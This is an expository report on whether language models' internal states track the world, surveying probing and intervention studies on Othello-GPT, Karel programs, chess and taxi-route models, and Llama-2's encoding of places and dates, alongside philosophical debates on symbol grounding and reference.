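# World-tracking states inside language models and what they show about meaning

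## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, and a purely textual model receives only text. Researchers have nevertheless found that some of the numbers such a model computes vary with facts about the things its text describes, such as the position of the pieces on a game board or the location of a city. In several cases they have altered those numbers, and the model's output has changed to match.

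People draw very different conclusions from these results. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating language models as human, notes that models trained only to predict text can develop internal states that track aspects of the world, but that some theories of meaning also require bodily action, participation in a society, or inquiry that answers to the truth. Part of the disagreement is real, and part arises because people often use "track", "represent" and "refer" interchangeably, although these words name different relations that call for different evidence.

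### How a language model works

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which the field calls an embedding. At this point the vector for "bank" is the same whether the sentence concerns rivers or money. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer does two things at every position in the text. An attention step brings in information from other positions, weighted by relevance; in "The student chose the class because it was easy", this is how the vector at "it" can come to carry information about the class. A small network then works on each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector already there, so that, leaving some technical rescaling aside,

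hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

where hₖ is the vector at a given position after layer k, aₖ is the contribution of attention and mₖ that of the small network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this running sum as a shared channel from which the parts of the model read and to which they write. The list of numbers at a given layer and position is an *activation*, and an *internal state* is an activation or a part of one.

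The model uses its final activations to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. It might put most of the probability on "be" after "To be or not to". To write a passage, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern all these steps. In *pre-training*, developers run the model over a corpus that often holds trillions of words. An algorithm compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce −log P(actual next token). The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. *Post-training* adapts it for use by training it further on examples of good responses and on human judgements of which answer is better, by norms such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.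 The difference between the stages matters for questions about meaning because a next-token prediction succeeds if it matches the text, whereas a judge who ranks answers for accuracy compares them with how things are.

Pre-training a model on text doesn't imply that it can contain only facts about text. The training objective defines success but leaves open how the model achieves it internally, so finding that out requires examining the model's internals. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a closely related mistake called the redescription fallacy, which is to infer from "the training rewarded token prediction" that "token prediction is all the system does".

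### Probes and interventions

Researchers use mechanistic interpretability to look for world-tracking states inside language models. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) defines it as explaining what AI systems do in terms of their internal mechanisms. Two of its tools bear most directly on meaning.

A *probe* is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a property from activations, which they call *decoding* the property. For example, a probe might use the activations at one layer to predict whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers train it on sentences with known answers and test it on new ones. Many probes only take a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, which amounts to looking for a direction in the space of possible activations. Directions have proved more useful than single units of the network because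 a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts.

High accuracy shows that researchers can read the information from the activations, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use an *intervention*, in which they deliberately change an activation and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. For example, if the model uses information about number, erasing that information should make it get verbs wrong. Lasri and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2022, and Millière and Buckner report that the erasure impaired subject-verb agreement.

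Barez and colleagues point out that researchers may find one causal path to a behaviour in an intervention experiment and miss others, and that a direction which steers the model towards or away from a concept may not be the only way the model encodes it. A successful intervention therefore establishes that the model relies on a state, but the model may also rely on others that the researchers have not found.

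### From tracking to referring

A thermometer has the word "temperature" printed above its scale. The height of its liquid *tracks* the temperature of the room, where a state tracks a feature if it varies reliably with that feature, however it comes to do so. The printed word never changes, so it tracks nothing. But the word, rather than the liquid, *refers* to temperature, because an expression refers to the particular thing or kind it is about. The word would still refer to temperature if the thermometer broke.

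Two further relations, using and representing, lie between tracking and referring. Suppose someone wires the thermometer to the boiler so that the heating comes on when the reading drops. The system now *uses* the feature it tracks, because its output depends causally on the state that carries that feature. Now suppose the afternoon sun falls on the glass and the reading climbs to 35 degrees in a room at 20. The reading is wrong because people made the thermometer to show the air temperature. A nail in the same sun expands just as reliably, but its expansion is not a mistake, since nobody made it to show anything. A *representation* is a state with content, one that can be correct or incorrect about something. *Misrepresentation* occurs when a representation presents things as being one way when they are another. The thermometer's makers and users supply its standard of correctness. The developers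 of a language model do not specify what its individual activations should show, so if there is a standard for them, it must come from somewhere else.

Millière and Buckner turn the first two relations into conditions that, they say, naturalistic theories of representation have converged on. The *information condition* requires that an internal state reliably carry information about the feature it supposedly represents. The *use condition* requires that this information help guide the system's later processing and behaviour, so that altering the state would change the behaviour in an intelligible way. Probes test the information condition, and interventions test the use condition. A state could pass both tests and still be only a link in the causal chain from input to output, with nothing to make it right or wrong. Explaining how it could be right or wrong requires a theory of what the state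 has the function of indicating, and such theories are usually based on the history of selection or learning that produced it.

Engineers commonly call any pattern of internal activity a "representation", while Chalmers reserves the word for a pattern that stands for something else, as the symbol "2" stands for the number two. A paper that reports a representation of some feature may therefore have shown only that a probe can decode the feature, without showing that the pattern stands for it.

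Whether a model's words refer to things is largely a separate question from whether its internal states track the world. Rhee (2026) observes in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that people refer to the mathematician Peano, or to electrons, without having perceived them, because testimony, books and scientific practice pass the reference on. If a model can inherit words in the same way, its word "Paris" might refer to Paris even if no internal state tracked the city. But if reference requires perception or intention, even a perfect internal map of France might not be enough. Rhee concludes that the interpretability findings do not show human reference in language models and support at most a derivative kind that depends on human language.

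### The dictionary and the octopus

The worry that a machine might manipulate symbols that mean nothing to it is older than language models. Harnad raised it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) about programs that combine symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone, where looking up a word only leads to more unknown characters. This is very hard for someone who already speaks a language, though cryptologists manage something similar by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and he considers this second learner more like a purely symbolic machine. People can interpret the machine's symbols, just as they can read a book, but that meaning is parasitic on the meanings in their heads.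 The *symbol grounding problem* is the problem of explaining how the meaning could instead be intrinsic to the system.

A language model's vectors are less arbitrary than Harnad's symbols, because training moves words that occur in similar contexts close together. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the problem remains. Closeness relates vectors only to each other, so a model that had only such relations would be like a dictionary that defines words only by other words. Their *vector grounding problem* asks how vectors that a model manipulates solely by their numerical values can have meaning and refer to things in the world without depending on outsiders' interpretations. A solution must supply *referential grounding*, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about, independently of an interpreter. Harnad's remedy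 was to tie elementary symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that linking words to stored images would be enough, because such links join one representation to another and leave open what connects the image to the world.

The best-known argument that text alone cannot solve the problem comes from the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define *form* as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and *meaning* as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents they can evoke. Understanding an expression is then recovering the intent from it. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the islanders discuss,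 but it is excellent at detecting patterns and in time predicts B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. The octopus cannot connect "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it repeats a compliment that B used to give in reply to similar-sounding messages. A may accept the answer, but only because A reads meaning into it. Finally, A is chased by a bear and begs for advice on building a weapon from a few sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller conclude that form alone does not contain enough signal to learn the relation between form and meaning, however much of it the learner sees.

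The octopus story contains two claims. The first is that a system trained only on the form of language will eventually respond in a way that exposes its lack of understanding. This seemed a safe prediction in 2020, when Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an early language model, the story's plea for help against a bear and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story with an octopus that the islanders may never detect. The second claim is that even then, the octopus's messages would mean something only to their readers. Good answers cannot refute this claim, however many there are, which is one reason to turn from behaviour to internal states.

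Evidence from inside the model does not answer every part of Bender and Koller's argument either. If meaning is a relation to communicative intents, a state that tracks coconuts is not yet a meaning, and Bender and Koller already grant that models learn a partial reflection of meaning from form. Such evidence can test whether a model trained on form learns only relations among words. By their own account, the argument does not cover systems whose training data specify more than form. Post-training on human judgements of accuracy arguably provides such data, so the hard case for both sides is a model that has only been pre-trained.

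### The claim at issue

Coelho Mollo and Millière take up that case and argue that post-training can ground a model's internal states in the world, because it favours states that help the model give accurate answers. They also make a claim they call more controversial, that pre-training on text alone may, in limited domains, select for internal states about the world. Their argument is roughly that there are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their leading example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on transcripts of a board game. In a 2026 Brains Blog post on their paper, they describe the pre-training argument as the more tentative of the two and as most plausible in formally constrained domains.

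They require less than the word "meaning" may suggest. The paper leaves open whether language models understand anything or have mental properties such as beliefs, and the post adds that a system can have states with content without being conscious. Chalmers, for example, finds it plausible that a thermostat represents the temperature as being 60 degrees, while allowing that it may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

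This report begins with board games and other closed worlds, where researchers know every fact that a state could track. It then covers places, dates and colours in models trained on ordinary text, interventions on such models, and their errors. That evidence is needed before it makes sense to ask when a match between internal and external structure amounts to representation, whether training can give a state the function of tracking something, and what, if anything, a model's words refer to.

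## Models trained on board games and other closed worlds

To test whether a model's internal state tracks some feature of a situation, researchers need to know that feature independently of the model. This is hard with ordinary text, because a news report or a story leaves most of the situation unsaid and nobody has a complete record of it. In a *closed world*, which has a fixed set of objects and explicit rules, a short program can compute the true state after every step. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess as a test for language models for this reason. The rules also determine what would follow from a move that nobody made, so researchers can check a model's predictions in imagined situations as well as real ones.

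Closed worlds also let the experimenter control the training data. If a model is trained only on lists of moves, any information it contains about the board cannot have come from a diagram or written rules. Because such a model has only been pre-trained, it is a natural test of Coelho Mollo and Millière's more tentative argument.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. A list of moves therefore shows where each disc was placed, but a reader has to work out which later moves flipped a disc to find its current colour.

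In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). The tokens start as arbitrary labels, and nothing in the input shows that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board at all. The main model learned from 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves, and a second model learned from a much smaller set of championship games. On games outside the training set, the main model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network.

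Memorising games would not produce this result. Li and colleagues trained a new model without any game that opens at C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on unseen sequences was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes that took only a weighted sum of the activations misread more than 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% or so they misread on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of their own misread only 1.7% of squares after the seventh layer of the main model, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network. On the championship model, they misread 9.4% in its best layer.

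The comparison with an untrained network is necessary because even random weights pass on some information about the moves, which a probe can use. But it does not rule out the possibility, raised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the probe, rather than the model, computed the board. A probe with a layer of its own can do some computing, and training might have given the model a tidier record of the moves, from which such a probe could work out the board more easily.

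Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by training the probe to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, classified 99.6% of squares correctly this way, compared with at most 75.0% in the same model when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty". A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. No weighted sum can compute this either-or combination, so a linear probe for black and white was bound to do badly on a model that encoded discs as mine or yours.

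Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score has no fixed meaning until someone has measured how well simple inputs predict the same thing. Nanda and colleagues had such a baseline. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game is right 61.8% of the time, so their probe's 99.6% accuracy is far above what a player could achieve without knowing the moves.

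Labeling discs relative to the current player suits the game, because the test for a legal move is then the same for both players. The first linear probes failed because the researchers guessed wrong about how the model would label the discs, which is a reason to interpret any failed probe with care. Nanda and colleagues also traced part of how the model computes the board state. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether its token has appeared, and a linear probe can read this with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step. Some of the units in the attention steps draw only on the current player's moves, and others only on the opponent's.

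Training a model to predict the next move may lead it to represent the board partly because a board worked out at one move helps predict many later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello model with one trained "myopically", so that the computation at each move adapts only to the prediction made there. Probes recovered much less of the board from the myopic model. That model also trained less stably and predicted moves less well, so the probes may have recovered less partly because the model was worse overall.

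The basic finding holds across several networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

### Flipping a disc

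*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the probing result to discovering that someone calling out legal moves has also laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that shows the exact state of the game. Intervening on the model is like swapping one seed and listening to the next call.

Li and colleagues ran the model on part of a game and gradually adjusted the activation at the latest move until the probe's output for one chosen square changed to a different state. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because later layers bring in information from earlier moves that still reflects the original board. The model then made its prediction from the altered activations.

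The second move of a game illustrates what a successful edit has to change. Letters name the rows and numbers name the columns. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, which traps the white disc on D5 against E5 and turns it black. White now has one disc, on E4, and three legal replies. If a researcher edits the activation so that D5 reads as white again, D5 changes from "yours" to "mine" in the relative code, because it is White's turn.

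| White's move | D5 black (as played) | D5 white (edited) | The line that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | legal | legal | traps D4 against E4 |
| E6 | legal | legal | traps E5 against E4 |
| C6 | legal | illegal | needs a black disc on D5 to trap |
| B5 | illegal | legal | traps C5 against D5 |
| D3 | illegal | legal | traps D4 against D5 |
| F5 | illegal | legal | traps E5 against D5 |

Changing one disc changes whether four of the six moves are legal. If the model uses the edited state, it should stop predicting C6 and start predicting B5, D3 and F5, even though the list of moves it received still contains only C5. No legal game can reach the edited board, because Black cannot play C5 without flipping D5.

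Li and colleagues scored each edit by taking the model's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counting the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. In this example, a model unaffected by the edit would still predict C6 and miss at least one of the three new moves, for at least two errors. Over 1,000 edits to boards that legal play can reach, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. Over another 1,000 edits to unreachable boards, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The unreachable boards are the stronger test because the model could not have learned the right answers for them from any game in its training data.

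Once Nanda and colleagues had the relative code, a much simpler edit worked. They added a multiple of one vector to the activation at each layer,

h′ = h + αw

where h is the original activation, w is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square, and α sets the strength of the push. Flipping a disc in this way left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing one left 0.02. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) applies a stricter protocol, which checks that every target board is a legal position and that its legal moves differ from those of the original.

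Edits can also show which squares matter to a given prediction. Li and colleagues altered the model's internal state for each square in turn and measured how much the probability of its chosen move fell. For the model trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always those that made the move legal. For the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as expected if its predictions also reflect strategy. The effects of an edit therefore make sense in terms of the game. The board state meets both the information condition and the use condition from Millière and Buckner, described in the previous section.

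The model appears to combine its internal board with at least one other method of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move onward, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Few squares are empty late in the game, and most of those are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Edits to the board still worked at this stage, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, which suggests that the model still uses the board.

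### A robot in a grid

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid with obstacles. In their version, the robot could only move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each instruction changes the robot's world, much as a move changes a board. They generated 500,000 random programs, ran each on five starting grids, and trained a model on text that gave the starting and final grids followed by the program. The text left out the grids in between. For 92.4% of new sets of grid pairs, the trained model wrote a program that turned every starting grid into its final grid.

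Jin and Rinard ran each program's instructions as the model wrote them. They trained probes to read, after every step, which way the robot faced, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A small nonlinear probe scored 79.1% on a combined measure of the three, and a linear probe scored 63.2%.

The worry that probes do their own computing is acute here, because the activations might hold only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to run the program. Jin and Rinard tested this by giving the instructions new meanings. In one version, left and right turns trade places. In another, all five meanings change, so that the instruction for turning right, for example, moves the robot forward. They ran the same programs under the new meanings, which sent the robot along different paths, and trained new probes to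 read those paths from the original activations. If the activations held only the grids and the list, a probe should learn to apply the new meanings as easily as the original ones. Instead, the score fell from 79.1% with the original meanings to 76.7% with the turns swapped and 66.7% with all five meanings changed.

The drop is evidence that the activations favour the true meanings, but its size is hard to interpret. In the harsher version, four of the five instructions turn the robot, compared with two in the original. The robot therefore changes direction more often, which alone may make its direction harder to read. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, and the difference is then only a little over two points. Jin and Rinard expected a smaller difference here because, obstacles aside, the new path mirrors the old one. But a fixed difference in difficulty would not explain why both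 gaps widened as the model got better at writing correct programs. The model probably supplies some of the information about the robot, and the probe computes the rest.

This control changes the probe's target but not the model's activations, so it tests tracking rather than use. The experiment still adds to the debate with Bender and Koller, who allowed that a system might learn meaning from programs paired with tests if its developers equipped it to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard did not equip their model to do this and trained it only to predict the next token.

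### Chess

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in records of real chess games. Linear probes could read the board from the model's activations, and Karvonen confirmed the result by editing the model's internal representation of the board. The model also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps with prediction because strong and weak players choose different moves. Adding a vector for high skill to the activations increased the model's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

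Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found states inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, that represent future moves. Leela receives the board as input, so the finding is about planning, not about whether a model can recover a board from a list of moves.

### How the board is computed

Othello-GPT must compute the board without going through the game in order, placing each disc and turning over the trapped ones. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take about as many layers as there are moves. The model is a transformer with eight layers, and a game has 60 moves.

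Researchers who analyzed the network in 2024 concluded that it relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that are often but not always right. Roughly, one unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also makes a mistake when one of those discs already belonged to the current player, which later layers then correct. Other units respond to specific arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites the same work for its account of how such a unit updates the internal board after a move that traps discs.

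This analysis undermines the idea that the model has learned the rules of Othello in anything like the form a rulebook gives them. The probing and editing results still stand, because the model does compute the board, even if by a clumsy method, and the analysis itself describes units that update it. The heuristics suggest that accuracy will be uneven, since the model may handle a pattern well in one corner and get it wrong in another.

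Cao and colleagues found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows over the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Li and colleagues' figure of 0.01% is compatible with this because it measures only how often the top prediction is illegal. Cao and colleagues also trained linear probes that distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and separate three kinds of illegal move: moves to an occupied square, moves that trap nothing and moves out of turn. They left open whether the model uses this information.

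### Different routes to the same state

A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will move legally in more than 99% of positions.

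Their alternative test rests on a simple requirement. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are possible after both. Write L(q) for the set of continuations that the rules allow from a state q, and Lᵐ(s) for the set that the model allows after a sequence s. The model has recovered the world if

Lᵐ(s) = L(q) for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q.

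It follows that Lᵐ(s₁) = Lᵐ(s₂) whenever s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state. To check this, Vafa and colleagues took two such sequences, generated 30 continuations from the model after one of them, and tested whether the model gave every token in those continuations a probability above 1% after the other sequence. One mismatch counts as a failure. A companion test takes pairs of sequences that lead to different states. Some continuations are valid after only one sequence in a pair, and the test measures how many of these the model allows after that sequence but not the other.

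Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models trained on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan taxi rides. Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from slightly varied versions of these, and some from random routes. All of them did well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was possible, and a linear probe could read the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. Vafa and colleagues also ran the tests on the two original Othello models.

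| Training data | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, varied shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random wanderings | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1.00 throughout. Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the taxi model trained on random wanderings, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. A true map with random errors added at the same rate came out much closer to Manhattan, so random mistakes do not explain these flaws. The models were also fragile: the one trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99% of the time, but only 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely.

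The taxi result shows that a probe can accurately read the current intersection from a model's internal state even though the model lacks a consistent map of the city. The probe tests whether the model tracks its location. A model can do this without correctly handling everything that follows from being there, so the probe's accuracy alone does not show that the model has a complete map.

For Othello, the result depends on the training data. The model trained on random games passes the test. Nanda and colleagues examined this model, and the best-known editing results come from it. The model trained on championship games fails, and some of its failure is real. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its moves with other legal moves chosen at random, only 5% of its games remained valid, compared with 97% for the other model. Its score of 0.00 is harder to interpret. Two move sequences that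 reach the same board can carry different information about the players, as Karvonen's finding about skill suggests, so a model that predicts human games well might reasonably predict different moves after each sequence. The test would count that as a failure to recognise the board.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests what a model carries over to a new task by taking one trained to predict Othello moves and training it further to output the board. When the model got the board wrong, its board often still had the right set of legal moves. The model was recovering "enough of" the board for its original task, without distinguishing boards that allow the same next moves. This limits claims about what the state tracks, because a state that matters only through the legal next moves might correspond to a coarser feature than the colour of all 64 squares. The edits to Othello-GPT do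 not fully settle this, because they were also scored by legal next moves.

### Attacks on chess models

Random tests can miss rare weaknesses, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for them deliberately. They trained 24 chess models on six sets of games, with four training methods, and had an opponent play White against each one. The opponent makes only legal moves, and its most effective strategy is to choose the one that leads the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. A model is *sound* if no legal sequence makes it choose an illegal move.

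None of the 24 models was sound. Those trained on the larger sets made legal predictions at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. But the opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a standard next-token model trained on ten million random games. A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, as just under 40% of its games ended in an illegal move. That figure rose to 86% when the games began with 30 random moves by each side, so some of the model's apparent command of the rules came from staying in familiar positions.

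A single illegal move violates soundness. A model that fails this standard has not fully learned the rules of chess, but it may still track the board most of the time and use what it tracks.

Balogh and Jelasity also claim that the board a probe reads has no causal role in the predictions of most of their models, which would matter more here. As evidence, they found that training a model to report the board alongside its moves hardly made it sounder. An attack that chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible was also a poor way to force illegal moves. When it did succeed against models trained on large datasets, the illegal move was usually illegal on the probe's board too, so the model made it even though its activations carried enough information to rule it out. For the ordinary model trained on ten million random games, only 14% of these moves would have been legal on the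 probe's board.

These results are evidence against assuming that a model always uses a board state that can be read from its activations. They don't show that the board state has no causal role, because Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the activations. They also probed only the last layer, and the model may have already used the board state to choose its move by then. Li and colleagues had found in Othello that editing only the deepest layers works poorly because too little computation remains to act on the edits. Karvonen edited the board state inside a chess model, which tests more directly whether the model uses it. The most plausible reading of the two chess studies is that chess models use the board state they track, but not consistently enough to prevent illegal moves.

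The models in these studies are small and specialised. *Grid-Bench* (2026) tests whether large general-purpose models can report the complete final state of a discrete world that changes step by step. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, reported it exactly right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64. The benchmark examines only answers, so it can't show whether the model failed to track the state internally or failed to report it.

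### What a closed world leaves out

Every move in the random Othello games is legal, so a model can predict those games well only if it favours legal moves, and tracking the board is one way to do that. Ordinary text, by contrast, includes mistakes, fiction and jokes, and pre-training rewards a model for predicting them as written. Accurate tracking of the world may still help, but no rule guarantees that the most likely next word will make a sentence true.

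When people play board games to win, they rarely make legal but bad moves, so a model trained on their games has little data from which to learn the difference between a bad move and an illegal one. In Othello, a probe that read the board from the model's internal states had an error rate of 9.4% for the model trained on championship games and 1.7% for the model trained on random games. The championship dataset was also more than a hundred times smaller, which may explain part of the gap. Whether success under fixed rules gives an internal board state the function of tracking the board, or only makes it useful, depends on how training selects such states.

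The other limit is that neither probing nor editing shows that the state is about anything beyond the list of moves. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes, the moves and the rules together determine a unique board at every step. "The model tracks the board" and "the model computes a certain function of its input" are therefore true in exactly the same cases, and no probe can tell them apart. Editing shows only that the model relies on the result of that computation, even when the result conflicts with the moves. The internal code also mirrors the layout of the board, but this doesn't settle what the state is about, because the moves and rules fix that layout too. The random games were never played on a board. Even in a real game, if a player knocked a disc over, the list of moves and the model's activations would stay the same.

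*MetaOthello* (2026) trains models on several versions of Othello in which the same moves produce different boards. This can distinguish an internal state that tracks the board from one that tracks only the moves. However, the moves and the version of the rules together still determine the board.

In Karvonen's chess work, the moves in a game are evidence of a player's skill but don't determine it. A strong player can have a bad game, so a model might estimate skill as well as the moves permit and still be wrong about the player. Ordinary text doesn't determine most of the facts it describes either. For example, a sentence that mentions a city doesn't usually determine where the city is.

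## Decoding places, dates and colours from models trained on ordinary text

The name "Caspian Sea" doesn't determine a latitude the way a list of Othello moves determines the board. If researchers give a model only that name and can read the sea's position from its activations, the information must have come from the model's training text, apart from any hints in the name.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran this test on tens of thousands of names. They used existing models, mainly three sizes of Meta's general-purpose Llama-2, instead of training one for the purpose as the board-game researchers had. These were the base versions, which have had no post-training, so the study bears on the hard case of a model that has only learned to predict text.

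### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names with known locations or dates. The worldwide places came from DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia, and each had at least 5,000 page views over three years, so they probably appeared in the models' training data. The last two columns show R² scores for the versions with 7 billion and 70 billion weights.

| What the probe predicts | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
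|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide (latitude and longitude) | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

They ran each name through the model and recorded the activation at its last token, layer by layer. They then fitted a linear probe, choosing the weights W that minimise

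‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of A is the activation for one name and each row of Y its true coordinates or date. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which limits how far the probe can memorise its training examples. They tested every probe on names that it had not seen.

R² compares the probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

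R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

For latitude, yᵢ is the true latitude of place i, ŷᵢ is the predicted latitude and ȳ is the average latitude of all the places. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average every time scores 0, and predictions worse than that score below 0. The formula squares the errors, so a few large ones can outweigh many small ones.

The probes' scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and they were higher for larger models. Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe barely helped, raising R² from 0.91 to 0.93 for places worldwide in the largest model. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name also made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models learn linear representations of space and time and have the "basic ingredients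 of a world model". They added that these representations do not yet amount to a causal model.

They also described how their result could mislead. Suppose a model had only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could give the feature for Kenya a weight equal to Kenya's latitude, do the same for every other country, and so place each town at the centre of its country. The model would represent only which country each town is in, and the probe would have learned the geography from the coordinates in its training data.

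To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one whole country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each target place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted position was. Lower is better, and random placement gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the share rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the target's country was left out, which is much worse but still far better than chance. The probe tended to place a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, and concede that a hierarchy of groupings, such as regions that contain countries, might produce the same pattern.

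### Control tasks

Doubts about what a probe adds are older than these experiments, and the standard response comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For their control task they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same probe to predict these tags. Nothing about grammar helps with this, so the probe has to memorise a tag for each word. They define

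selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

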